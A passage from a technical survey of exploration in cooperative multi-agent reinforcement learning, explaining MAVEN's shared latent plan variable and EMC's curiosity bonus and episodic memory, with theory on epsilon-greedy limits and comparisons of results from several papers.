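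The method helps only if one of the 16 numbers encodes the right plan. The two agents in the ten-step game have over a million possible sequences of joint actions, so if the 16 plans were arbitrary, the chance that one of them was right would be about 1 in 65,000. The method therefore depends on how well training forms the plans. In MAVEN, training pushes different values of the latent variable towards recognisably different behaviour.

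The idea of keeping one random choice for a whole episode comes from single-agent learning. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband et al., 2016) modifies DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, by putting several output heads on a shared body. Each head produces a full set of Q-values, starts from different random weights and learns towards its own target. The heads' Q-values become similar in situations the agent has visited often, but may still differ in those it has rarely seen. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a head at random, and the agent follows that head's preferred actions until the episode ends.

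If one head overrates a distant, unexplored state, the agent travels all the way there. The outcome enters the shared replay buffer, where the other heads can also learn from it. The estimated value of an overrated path falls after the agent tries it, while more heads come to favor a good path. Exploration therefore declines in familiar states without a fixed schedule.

Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of states with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. An agent that can't plan its exploration over many steps needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Their version that used one head for the whole episode scaled to long chains, while a version that picked a new head at every step did not. Both had the same kind of network, so the difference came from committing to one head.

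If each agent in a team picked its own head, the agents would commit to plans that do not fit together, so a multi-agent version also has to use one random draw for the whole team. CTDE allows this because the algorithm can send the drawn number to all the agents during training.

### When epsilon-greedy is enough

Epsilon-greedy exploration can take exponentially long, yet it works well in many practical problems. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out to explain which tasks it can solve efficiently. Their measure is the myopic exploration gap, written α. For a task with a limited number of states, it is

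α = max [ V(π′) − V(π) ] / √c

Here π is the current greedy policy and V is a policy's expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maximum is over all alternative policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1 such that, at every step, neither π nor π′ reaches any state and action more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. So c measures how badly exploration undersamples the states and actions needed to learn that π′ is better.

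The alternative only has to be a better policy near the agent's current one. The agent can then switch to it and explore from there. A modest improvement that random actions often reach can give a larger gap than a large improvement they almost never reach.

Dann and colleagues prove that the agent uses policies with a gap of at least α for at most about H²d/α² episodes, where H is the horizon and d measures the complexity of the set of value functions. They also prove a lower bound of order d/α², so the dependence on α cannot be improved in general. In the worst case, the only better policy needs an unlikely action at every step. Exploration picks a given action with probability at least ε/k, so c can be as large as (k/ε)ᴴ, and the bound on episodes then grows exponentially with the horizon.

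The ten-step game comes close to that case. The only policy with a return above 10 earns 13, an improvement of 3/13 after scaling, so a team at 10 has no intermediate policy with a return of 11 or 12 to learn first. At ε = 0.05, a team that favours the A branch has c ≈ 2,500 and a gap of about 0.005. A team that favours the B branch has c ≈ 3.8 million and a gap of about 0.0001. Since the number of episodes needed scales with 1/α², the second team needs about 1,500 times as many.

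### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed every state, transition and reward in 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by estimating the Q-values of completely random play and always taking the highest-valued action. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, solved 80 of those 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

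They explain this with a simple planning procedure. At each step, the procedure tries every sequence of the next j actions, follows each sequence with random play m times, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions and T steps per episode, the total cost is T²Aʲm steps, which they rewrite as T²Aᴴ with

H = j + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It replaces the full length T in the exponent. H is small when random play after a good first action already earns noticeably more than random play after a bad one. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about T, so the exponent is about as large as before.

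For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. Across the 155 environments, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. A threshold on the bound predicted with 86% accuracy whether either algorithm would succeed.

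The ten-step game has a long effective horizon even though it gives a reward at every step, because dense rewards shorten the effective horizon only if they distinguish good actions from bad ones. After a correct first joint action, random play reaches step 10 on average only once in 65,536 attempts, and until then both branches give the same rewards. The procedure would therefore have to search nearly all ten steps ahead to tell the branches apart.

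Laidlaw and colleagues criticise the myopic exploration gap because bounds based on it are impractical and often too large to be informative. But their main comparison on the 155 environments leaves the gap out, so it does not show how well the gap ranks tasks by difficulty. Dann and colleagues themselves note that the gap's exact value is hard to determine, but their analysis allows for random transitions. The effective horizon, as first defined, covers only deterministic environments with a finite set of actions, and it ignores generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

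### What carries over to teams

Both results concern a single agent, but their definitions also apply to a team in centralised training if we treat the team as one agent that sees the full state and chooses among kⁿ joint actions. If the agents explore independently, the worst-case c becomes (k/ε)ⁿᴴ. The effective-horizon bound likewise contains kⁿᴴ, so a team of ten with an effective horizon of 2 has the same exponent as one agent with an effective horizon of 20.

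For large teams, that bound is far too pessimistic. The battle of 27 Marines has about 10⁴² joint actions per step, and the planning procedure would have to try them all. QMIX won about half its test battles on that map after at most 10 million steps. Value factorisation lets each agent learn about its own actions from experience in which its teammates acted in many different ways, so the team doesn't have to try every combination.

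Dann and colleagues' guarantee does not transfer to QMIX either, because it assumes that the set of value functions contains the optimal one and the exact result of every learning update. The monotonicity constraint breaks this assumption wherever the payoff is nonmonotonic, as at the first step of the ten-step game. QMIX can therefore stay on the wrong branch even after exploration has found the right plan.

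For any team and any value function, suppose a reward requires completing a joint plan and no earlier signal points to that plan. If the agents complete the plan with probability p per episode, they need 1/p episodes on average to collect the reward for the first time. Factorising the value function can speed up learning after that, but raising p requires a different way of exploring or intermediate rewards that guide the agents through the plan.

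## MAVEN: one shared latent variable per episode

Mahajan and colleagues built MAVEN on QMIX, keeping the individual Q-values, the monotonic mixing network and each agent's separate choice of action. They added the latent variable z, which the whole team shares for one episode.

### From the draw of z to the team's actions

The top-level policy, a small network, draws z from 16 possible values, given the initial state and a random number.

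Each agent then computes its Q-values with a network that has an input layer for the current observation, a recurrent layer that carries a summary of the history, and an output layer with one Q-value per action. According to *QVMix and QVMix-Max* (Leroy, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), a hypernetwork computes the weights of the output layer from z. The same history can therefore lead to different Q-values and different best actions under different values of z. The earlier layers are the same for every z, so what they learn about interpreting observations under one value carries over to the others.

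For any fixed z, the mixing network combines the agents' values into a team value Q(s, u; z), where s is the state and u the joint action. This is an ordinary QMIX function. Its training loss is also the one from QMIX, with z added:

L_QL = E[ ( Q(s, u; z) − [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′; z) ] )² ]

The same z appears on both sides, so the value of a step estimates the reward the team will collect if it keeps that z for the rest of the episode.

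The top-level policy chooses z once per episode and learns from the episode's total reward. A policy-gradient update makes a value of z more likely if high returns followed it. When every episode starts in much the same state, the policy is in effect choosing among 16 values by their average return. When starting states vary, it can choose different values for different states. Mahajan and colleagues plotted the initial states on the StarCraft map 3s5z with the z drawn for each, and found that clusters of similar states came to receive the same value as training went on.

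This arrangement can also get around the monotonicity constraint. No single monotonic function can represent the first step of the ten-step game, but the Q-function for one value of z can rank A highest for both agents while the Q-function for another value ranks B highest. Both functions are monotonic, and the top-level policy can compare the returns they lead to.

### Keeping the values of z apart

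Nothing described so far makes the 16 values of z produce different behaviour. All 16 Q-functions train on the same task and rewards, so they can all end up with the same greedy behaviour. Drawing z would then have no effect, and MAVEN would explore just as QMIX does.

Mahajan and colleagues prevent this with a mutual-information term. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, here how much the team's behaviour in an episode reveals about its z:

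J_MI = H(z) − H(z | σ(τ))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and τ is the episode's sequence of states and joint actions. The operator σ replaces each agent's chosen action with probabilities that rise smoothly with its Q-values. This lets gradient descent adjust the Q-networks directly, which it can't do through the choice of the highest Q-value because that choice changes abruptly.

With 16 equally likely values, H(z) is ln 16, or about 2.77. The mutual information between z and the episode is also 2.77 if each value leads to a distinct style of play, because the episode then reveals z, and it is 0 if all the values lead to the same play.

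Computing H(z | σ(τ)) exactly would require the true probability p of each z given the trajectory, and that is intractable for neural networks. MAVEN trains another network, the discriminator, to approximate it. The discriminator takes the trajectory as input and outputs a probability q for each value of z. Adding and subtracting log q gives

J_MI = H(z) + E[ log q(z | σ(τ)) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound that the algorithm can compute:

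J_MI ≥ J_V = H(z) + E[ log q(z | σ(τ)) ]

The discriminator is a classifier that identifies z from the way the team played. J_V rises when the classifier improves and when the agents' behaviour becomes easier to classify. The second effect keeps the team's behaviour distinct for different values of z. A discriminator that gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 yields a bound of 2.77 + ln 0.9 = 2.67. If the 16 behaviours are identical, the discriminator can do no better than give each value a probability of 1/16, and the bound is 0. An untrained discriminator can also output 1/16 for each value when the behaviours differ. The bound is then much too low, and the agents get little useful training signal.

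The term may explain how MAVEN found the hidden reward in Mahajan and colleagues' run of the ten-step game. On either branch, a deviation at steps 2 to 9 ends the episode and forfeits all later rewards, while a deviation at step 10 loses at most the last reward. Policies for two values of z that take the same branch therefore lose the least reward by differing only at step 10, and on the A branch one of those differences earns the 13. However, MAVEN did not learn this reliably when Xu and colleagues retested it on the corrected game.

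The full objective is

max J_RL(θ) + λ_MI J_V(υ, φ, η, ψ) − λ_QL L_QL(φ, η, ψ)

J_RL is the expected return of the top-level policy, whose parameters are θ. The other parameters belong to the discriminator (υ), the hypernetwork that processes z (φ), the agents' networks (η) and the mixing network (ψ). The diversity term, J_V, does not include the top-level policy, so it does not stop that policy from drawing the same z every time. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 prevents this.

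λ_QL is 1 throughout. λ_MI is 1 in the ten-step game but only 0.001 on SMAC. There the diversity term can add at most 0.001 × 2.77 ≈ 0.003 to the objective, about as much as a typical error of 0.05 in the team's value takes away, on a scale where a perfect battle earns 20. It can probably tip close choices between actions, but it has little force where one action clearly has the higher estimated value.

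### Sharing z without communication

After training, the agents still need the same value of z, but the simulator no longer provides it. Sending it takes only four bits per episode, though that is still communication.

*A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes two ways to avoid it. Its method, VM3-AC, gives all agents a common random input at every step. Before deployment, each agent can receive the same random number generator, seed and starting time, so the generators produce identical sequences. Alternatively, all agents can replace the random input with its average, which they know in advance.

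Theoretical work makes the same kind of assumption. In a protocol from *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), all players observe the same sequence of random bits before the first game and later use it to select the same joint policy without communicating. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), each agent rebuilds a common signal from a public seed at each step and adds private noise to it.

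A shared seed works only while the agents stay synchronised. An agent that restarts or miscounts the episodes will usually draw a different z than its teammates do and follow a different plan. MAVEN's draw also depends on the initial state, and each agent observes only part of that state. If the initial state varies and some of it is hidden from some agents, they can't all compute z without communication, even with a shared seed.

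If a task always starts the same way, the team can fix z at its best value after training and needs neither messages nor seeds. This works because a random mixture of plans never earns more on average than the best plan in it. The random draw is useful for exploration, which happens in the simulator.

### StarCraft results

Mahajan and colleagues trained MAVEN for 10 million steps on the SMAC maps, with 12 random initialisations, and tested it in 32 battles every 100,000 steps. They compared it with QMIX, independent Q-learning, COMA (which learns policies directly, using a central value estimate) and QTRAN (a factorisation method that replaces the monotonicity constraint with penalties).

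On corridor and 6h_vs_8z, two Super Hard maps, MAVEN's median win rate was well above that of every other method. It was about level with QMIX on the Easy and Hard maps, including 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots face an identical army. QTRAN won no battles on most maps and did best on 2s3z, where it was behind both MAVEN and QMIX.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the gains to coordinated exploration, which on corridor should help the Zealots find good positions quickly. The result is consistent with that explanation, but QMIX was a weak baseline on these two maps, where it had won almost no battles in Rashid and colleagues' tests. In MAVEN's experiments, ε fell to 0.05 after 50,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Rashid and colleagues later found that QMIX can win battles on corridor if ε falls more slowly. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative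 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports best median win rates of 100% on corridor and 93% on 6h_vs_8z for a tuned QMIX, so neither map requires a shared latent variable.

### Two maps built to test exploration

The units in a SMAC battle start fighting almost immediately, so the benchmark is a poor test of how well agents search a large space. Mahajan and colleagues therefore designed two more maps.

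In 2-corridors, two Marines can reach an enemy Zealot by a short corridor or a long one. After 5 million steps, halfway through training, the short corridor closes. QMIX's win rate collapsed and did not recover, while MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor. "MAVEN: Multi-Agent Variational Exploration" attributes the switch to the fact that some values of z already represented the long route. The top-level policy only had to shift its probability towards those values, and the agents did not have to learn the route from scratch.

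This is good evidence that MAVEN can retain an alternative plan, but it is less informative as a comparison of exploration methods. QMIX's ε had been at its final value for nearly 5 million steps when the corridor closed, so the team was almost greedy when it needed to search again. Raising ε after the closure would have been an obvious remedy and would have made the comparison fairer.

The other map, zealot_cave, is a branching cave with a Zealot at every junction. Two Marines have to learn to kite, retreating between shots so that the Zealot can't reach them. They get an extra reward only if they turn right at every junction except the last, so, as in the ten-step game, they have to repeat one choice and then change it at the end. If each junction has two branches, every additional level doubles the number of routes, but only one route earns the extra reward.

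MAVEN earned a higher average reward than all the other methods in caves of depth 3 and depth 4. This result is more relevant to committed exploration than the SMAC scores because the reward lies at the end of a long joint route. However, the same group made both the map and the method, and the caves are shallow. Two depths are too few to show how quickly MAVEN's advantage grows or shrinks with the length of the plan.

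### Which parts matter

Mahajan and colleagues removed parts of MAVEN one at a time on a scenario called micro_corridor, keeping 16 values of z.

Replacing the learned top-level policy with a uniform draw lowered performance, and also removing the mutual-information term lowered it further. With neither part, the method resembles a team form of Bootstrapped DQN, where the plans differ only because their initial weights differ. Restoring only the learned policy recovered some of the performance, so both parts help. A learned policy can spend more episodes on promising values of z, whereas a uniform draw keeps returning to poor ones.

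The MAVEN paper also compared two forms of the diversity term. In one, the discriminator predicts z at every step, and in the other it predicts z only from the whole trajectory. The per-step form should spread the differences between behaviours evenly over the episode, while the trajectory form lets two behaviours look alike for a long time and differ at a few decisive moments. The two forms performed similarly in most scenarios.

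Having more values of z was loosely associated with better performance on some maps, but not on micro_corridor. More values give the team more plans to try, but each plan gets less training. For example, if episodes last 100 steps, 10 million steps contain 100,000 episodes. If all values are drawn equally often, each gets 6,250 episodes with 16 values and about 1,560 with 64.

None of these experiments varied how long the agents keep z. The ablations test only the learned draw of z and the diversity objective. The main claim of committed exploration is that persistence matters, and a version that drew a new z at every step would have shown whether this is true for MAVEN. Osband and colleagues made that comparison for a single agent.

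### Tests by other groups

Leroy, Ernst and colleagues compared MAVEN and QMIX with their own method, QVMix, which adds a separate estimate of each state's value to QMIX. They used eight SMAC maps, with ten runs on each. On seven maps, MAVEN and QMIX both won at least 96% of their test battles, so those results can't show which is better. On 3s5z, MAVEN won 40.8%, QMIX 40% and QVMix 86.6%. Leroy and colleagues attribute QVMix's advantage to more accurate values, since QMIX and MAVEN both overestimated their returns, so exploration was apparently not the problem on that map. The comparison includes no Super Hard map, so it doesn't contradict MAVEN's gains on corridor and 6h_vs_8z.

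In *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022) changed SMAC so that two learning teams could fight each other. They trained 210 teams per map with MAVEN, QMIX and QVMix, using a scripted opponent, self-play or a population of five teams, and rated them all with the Elo system from chess. QMIX ranked highest with three Marines a side, and QVMix ranked highest on 3s5z. MAVEN teams had the lowest ratings on both maps. These maps are easy by SMAC's standards, but the opponents vary, unlike in the original. A team that fixes z before meeting the enemy can't use z to respond to what the enemy does, though its agents can still react through their observations. This may have hurt MAVEN's performance, but Leroy and colleagues did not find the cause.

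*Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence against MAVEN on sparse rewards. Every method was built on the same QMIX network, and both MAVEN and the plain QMIX baseline used annealed epsilon-greedy. The table gives average returns over five runs, or win rates for the two StarCraft maps. In the foraging tasks, agents collect food on a grid.

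| Task | Reward | MAVEN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | sparse | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Sparse Spread | sparse | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Foraging, 10×10 grid, 3 agents, 3 food items | sparse | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 3 agents, 5 food items | sparse | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 3 food items | sparse | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 5 food items | sparse | 0.04 | 0.15 |
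| Adversary | dense | 19.57 | 18.20 |
| StarCraft 2s_vs_1sc, win rate | dense | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft 3s_vs_5z, win rate | dense | 0.29 | 0.13 |

MAVEN was behind by more than a factor of two on all six sparse-reward tasks, where committed exploration should help most. It did better than QMIX on 3s_vs_5z, but with only five runs the confidence intervals overlap (0.29 ± 0.12 against 0.13 ± 0.11).

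A likely reason is that until some value of z earns a reward, all returns are zero, so the top-level policy has no basis for preferring one value to another. Meanwhile, the diversity term keeps 16 behaviours apart, and each gets about a sixteenth of the data. Plain QMIX puts all its data into one behaviour, and when random actions find some food, it can build on that immediately.

Tuning may also have contributed. Zhao and colleagues chose each method's settings on one task per benchmark and used them for all the others in that benchmark. In the original experiments, MAVEN's diversity weight differed by a factor of a thousand between the ten-step game and SMAC, so one setting for a whole benchmark may suit MAVEN badly.

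VM3-AC's experiments are more favorable to the idea. They include a version of MAVEN built on an actor-critic method, in which a separate network chooses the actions. On four tasks with continuous actions, this version beat the same method without a latent variable, but it did not beat VM3-AC. It has no monotonic mixing network, so escaping the monotonicity constraint can't explain the gain. A shared random input with a diversity term seems to help in its own right, at least where rewards are dense enough to learn from. VM3-AC also outperformed MAVEN in a sparser version of SMAC, which gave a reward only when a unit died and applied a time penalty.

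*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls MAVEN very influential but complex, and says that more recent methods can outperform it. For exploration in general, it recommends trying a standard method first and adding an exploration method only if that fails, because the added objectives can make a team perform worse than it would with the base method alone.

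### What the latent variable leaves unsolved

The diversity term rewards behaviours for differing from one another, regardless of how well they perform. Sixteen distinguishable behaviours earn the full 2.77 even if they all lose the battle. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to mutual-information methods generally, that agents can coordinate closely on a joint strategy that earns little reward. MAVEN relies on the top-level policy to select the valuable behaviours.

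Gupta and colleagues tested MAVEN in a predator-prey game where eight agents hunt three prey. To capture a prey, at least three agents next to it have to attempt the capture at the same moment. A capture earns 1 point, while an attempt by only one or two agents is penalised. MAVEN learned the game without a penalty and with a penalty of 0.004, but failed at 0.008 and above. Gupta and colleagues' own method solved it at every penalty up to 0.016, the largest they trained on. They argue that MAVEN learns a varied set of monotonic value functions but doesn't concentrate on the joint actions that the team would need to try more often to overcome relative overgeneralisation.

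MAVEN also keeps epsilon-greedy exploration, so random actions still interrupt the plan. This does less damage than in QMIX, because an agent returns to the plan for the current z after a random action. However, a single random action can still ruin a plan that allows no mistakes.

The random actions also affect the learned values. Each z has its own Q-function, but all of these functions are monotonic and train on epsilon-greedy data. In the 10.4 payoff game, a team that had discovered (A, A) under one value of z could therefore stop choosing it at the usual final ε, just as a QMIX team could.

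Finally, the team still has to search for the right plan, now among values of z. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) makes this point and also notes that MAVEN does not encourage the agents to visit new states. If all 16 behaviours stay in one half of a map and the reward is in the other, the discriminator can still identify z perfectly, and no term in the objective pushes the team to cross.

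## EMC: curiosity about individual Q-values, with an episodic memory

Zheng and colleagues took the other route to committed exploration, an intrinsic reward meant to draw a team towards unfamiliar situations. They called their method EMC, short for episodic multi-agent reinforcement learning with curiosity-driven exploration.

Curiosity is a common form of intrinsic reward for single agents. A network learns to predict something about the situations the agent visits, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the prediction error. The error is large in unfamiliar situations, where the network has had little training, and shrinks as they become familiar. It is less obvious what the network should predict for a team.

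### Novelty of the whole state or of one agent's view

One option is to base the curiosity bonus on predicting the global state. If the wall in the grid game splits the 11-by-12 grid in half, each agent can stand on 66 squares and the pair has 66² = 4,356 joint positions. Two agents in far corners earn as much for a new joint position as two agents beside their goals. Each additional agent with 66 squares would multiply the number of joint positions by 66.

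The other option is to predict each agent's own observations, which leaves only 66 positions per agent to learn. But over most of the grid, an agent's observations are the same wherever its teammate is, so this bonus gives the agents no reason to approach their goals at the same time.

Zheng and colleagues built both versions as baselines. In each, a fixed network with random weights turns its input into a vector, and a second network learns to predict that vector. QPLEX-Global uses the global state as input and QPLEX-Local uses the agents' own histories.

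Na, Seo and Moon (2024), in *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested another bonus for new global states on StarCraft. The bonus grows with a state's distance from earlier states in the same episode. With a weight of 0.1 it made QPLEX worse, and with 0.01 it performed about as well as EMC on one map, 5 Marines against 6. They conclude that finding a new state does not in itself improve coordination.

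### Why an agent's Q-value depends on its teammates

EMC predicts each agent's individual Q-value instead. The input is still only that agent's history, so the number of situations stays manageable, but training on the shared reward makes the Q-value depend on what its teammates do.

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* derives the exact dependence for VDN, where the team's value is the sum of the individual ones:

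Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ y | h_i, a_i ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[ y ] + w_i(h_i)

Here y is the learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. The first term is the average target when agent i takes action a_i and its teammates act as they did in the data. The second term subtracts most of the average target over all joint actions in the data. The last term, w_i, can take any values that sum to zero across the team, and it doesn't affect which action an agent prefers.

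The factor (n − 1)/n makes the individual values add up correctly. If every joint action has a target of 10, each of two agents gets 10 − 5 = 5, and the sum is 10. Subtracting the whole average would give both agents 0.

In the grid game with a penalty of 2, the moment when both agents stand next to their goals can be treated as a one-step game. If each agent steps onto its goal 20% of the time, as at ε = 1, the average reward for stepping is 0.4. The average over all joint actions is −0.24, so agent 1's Q-value for stepping is 0.4 − (−0.24)/2 = 0.52. If only the teammate changes and steps half the time, agent 1's average reward for stepping becomes 4, the overall average becomes 0, and the Q-value becomes 4. Agent 1 may have seen and done the same things as before, but a network that had learned to predict 0.52 would now be far off, and EMC would give a bonus there.

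The first term does not depend on VDN, so the Q-values of an agent learning alone from the shared reward would also change with its teammate's behaviour. VDN adds the subtraction. If a reward depends only on what a teammate does, agent i's Q-values include just 1/n of it under VDN, whereas those of an agent learning alone would include all of it. VDN's individual values therefore put relatively more weight on outcomes that the agent's own action affects.

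The formula assumes that the agents chose their actions independently, with every action possible, and that each agent's observation is enough to identify the full state. The grid game violates the second assumption by design. A replay buffer can violate the first, because it mixes data from many stages of training. If both agents rarely stepped onto their goals early on and both often do so later, their actions are correlated in the combined data even though they were independent at each stage. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect Q-values to carry information about teammates, but it only approximately describes the values that EMC's networks learn.

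### From prediction errors to a bonus

EMC computes the bonus in a module separate from the one that controls the agents:

1. A VDN learns individual Q-values from the task's reward alone.
2. A slowly changing copy of these networks supplies the target for prediction. Each update moves the copy 5% of the way towards the current networks, so it takes about 14 updates to cover half the distance.
3. A predictor for each agent, with the same architecture, learns to reproduce the copy's Q-values from the agent's history.
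4. The bonus is the average distance between the two sets of values.

In symbols,

r_int = (1/n) Σ ‖ Q̃_i(h_i, ·) − Q_i(h_i, ·) ‖

where Q̃_i is the predictor's output, Q_i is the target, and the distance covers the values of all the agent's actions, not only the one it took. The agents themselves learn from the usual target with the weighted bonus added:

r + β r_int + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′)

Because the modules are separate, the bonus never enters the values that the predictors learn. If it did, those values would shift whenever the bonus shifted, and the bonus would partly depend on itself. Zheng and colleagues also separate the modules because the errors caused by VDN's limited form would otherwise accumulate. The separation also lets the controlling module use any factorisation, and they tried VDN, QMIX and QPLEX.

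Because the bonus is an average of individual terms, an agent that reaches a badly predicted situation adds the same amount to the team's bonus whatever its teammates are doing at that step. Coordination affects the bonus only indirectly, through the teammates' effect on the individual Q-values.

The weight β decays during training so that the task's reward eventually determines what the agents learn. Zheng and colleagues multiply it by 0.9 every 200,000 steps, which halves it after about 1.3 million steps and leaves 35% of it after 2 million.

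The starting value of the curiosity weight differs greatly between tasks. On StarCraft, EMC used 0.05 for three Super Hard maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z) and 0.0001 for all the others. If the average prediction error is 1, a weight of 0.05 adds 5 points over a 100-step battle, a quarter of the largest possible return, while a weight of 0.0001 adds 0.01 points. On 14 of the 17 maps, EMC was therefore close to QPLEX with an episodic memory and almost no curiosity.

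### A table of the best returns so far

The episodic memory is meant to help EMC learn quickly from good episodes once exploration has found them, without waiting for Q-learning to propagate the reward back one step at a time.

Single-agent methods often respond by replaying the experiences with the largest learning errors more frequently. Zheng and colleagues argue that this works badly with value factorisation, because part of the error comes from values the factorised function cannot represent. In the 10.4 payoff game, for example, VDN's errors remain however often it trains on them.

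During training, EMC instead stores outcomes in a table of up to a million entries. Each entry holds the highest return, H, that the team has collected from a given state onwards. EMC computes the entry's key, φ(s), by multiplying the global state by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to four numbers. When a new episode passes through a state whose key lies within a small distance δ of an existing key, EMC keeps the larger of the two returns. Otherwise it adds a new entry.

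The table then provides a second learning target, the reward plus the best stored return from the next state, and the loss becomes

L = ( y − Q_tot )² + λ ( r + γ H(φ(s′)) − Q_tot )²

where y now includes the curiosity bonus and λ is 0.1 or 0.01. The loss is smallest when Q_tot is a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose that all values are 0, the team collects its first reward of 10 at the end of a 20-step path, and discounting is negligible. With λ = 0.1, every earlier step on the path is pulled at once towards (0 + 0.1 × 10)/1.1 = 0.91. Ordinary Q-learning would initially move only the last step.

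Storing the maximum also counteracts relative overgeneralisation, because failures caused by a teammate's random action never lower an entry. In the grid game, one joint arrival puts a 10 in the table, and it stays there however many lone arrivals follow.

### How a lucky outcome gets locked in

The same rule misleads the team when the return of 10 came from luck. Suppose a state leads to a win worth 10 one time in ten and to a loss of 2 otherwise, whatever the team does. Its true value is −0.8, but its entry in the table is 10. With λ = 0.1, a step into this state gets the value (−0.8 + 1)/1.1 = 0.18, so the team prefers it to an alternative worth 0.

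The error grows further back along the path. Every earlier state also has a stored return of 10, so each step back closes another eleventh of the gap between the estimated value and 10. Ten steps before the gamble, the estimated value is 5.8. With λ = 0.01 it is 0.22, which is still above 0 but much less harmful.

This kind of error can occur even without randomness. The table is indexed by the full state, which the agents cannot see when they act, so the best return from a state may depend on choices that no agent could reliably make from its own observations. Even a return that the team can repeat may be lower than the best possible one. The memory then pulls the values towards the best outcome so far, which makes the team less likely to explore alternatives.

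Zheng and colleagues tested weights from 0.001 to 0.5 on three maps. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 generally worked well, but 0.5 hurt performance on 3s_vs_5z. They attribute that drop to this effect and suspect it also explains why EMC fell behind on a few maps. They acknowledge that the memory may cause problems in random environments.

Na and colleagues make the related criticism that the random matrix ignores which features of a state matter for the return, so a small change in the state can change the key a lot. To be safe, δ has to be tiny, and the memory then recalls little more than identical states. They add that EMC's memory weight had to be reduced to almost zero on the Super Hard maps.

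Their own method, EMU, learns the key with a network trained to reconstruct the state and predict its stored return. It also replaces the extra loss with a reward for moving to states that lie on a fully successful episode. The reward is scaled by the share of visits that led to success. This stops the memory from promoting the best of several failures. The change would not remove the error in the one-in-ten example, where a success share of 0.1 pulls the values towards 10 about as strongly as λ = 0.1 does.

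Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose another fix for this problem in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They find that EMU's learned keys can still place losing positions among winning ones, and that the stored returns then inflate Q-values. Their method shrinks the reward when neighbouring entries are inconsistent, meaning that H(s) is far from r + γH(s′). On the corridor map, this suppressed the reward for a losing plan in which the Zealots split three and three, and kept it for a winning plan in which one Zealot lured enemies away from the other five. They report gains over EMU of up to 24 percentage points on Super Hard maps. However, entries from the same lucky episode are perfectly consistent, so the check would not change the reward on the path to the one-in-ten gamble.

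### The grid game at five penalties

Zheng and colleagues tested EMC on the grid game with penalties p from 0 to 2 and a reward of 10 for arriving together. An agent that steps onto its goal gets a positive average payoff when 10q > p(1 − q), or q > p/(10 + p), where q is the probability that its teammate also steps onto its goal. A teammate that is next to its goal but rates another action highest steps onto the goal with probability ε/5, so the average payoff is positive only if ε > 5p/(10 + p).

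| Penalty | Teammate must step onto its goal more than | Minimum ε | Methods that learned to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | all except plain QPLEX and independent Q-learning |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.24 | EMC, QPLEX-Global, QPLEX-Local |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.45 | EMC, QPLEX-Global, QPLEX-Local |
| 1.5 | 13% | 0.65 | EMC |
| 2 | 17% | 0.83 | EMC |

If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, it stays above 0.83 for only about 9,000 steps. Methods without a bonus failed whenever there was a penalty. QPLEX-Local learned faster than QPLEX-Global at the two smaller penalties, as expected from its smaller search space, but neither learned to win at penalties of 1.5 or 2.

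The main test used a penalty of 2 and six random initialisations. By median win rate, EMC won the game with VDN, QMIX or QPLEX as its controlling module, and all the other methods failed. VDN and QMIX succeeded even though neither can represent the payoffs around the goals exactly. If a team often tries the joint step, the fitted values only need to rank that step first.

Maps of where the agents went support the explanation. After 15,000 steps, all three curiosity methods had explored the grid evenly. By 60,000 steps, QPLEX-Global was still visiting all configurations without preference, QPLEX-Local had moved towards the goals without coordinating there, and EMC's bonus was concentrated near the goals, where the Q-values were still changing. By 150,000 steps, EMC had found the winning policy. Its bonus drew both agents to their goals during the same period, so they were there together often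 enough for the step to be worthwhile.

Na and colleagues reran the grid game without the curiosity bonus, lowering ε over a longer schedule of 200,000 steps. With the memory alone, QPLEX learned faster at first but then settled on poor policies in some of the six runs. EMC's success in this game therefore depended on curiosity, and the longer ε schedule did not replace it.

### Noisy rewards and random errors

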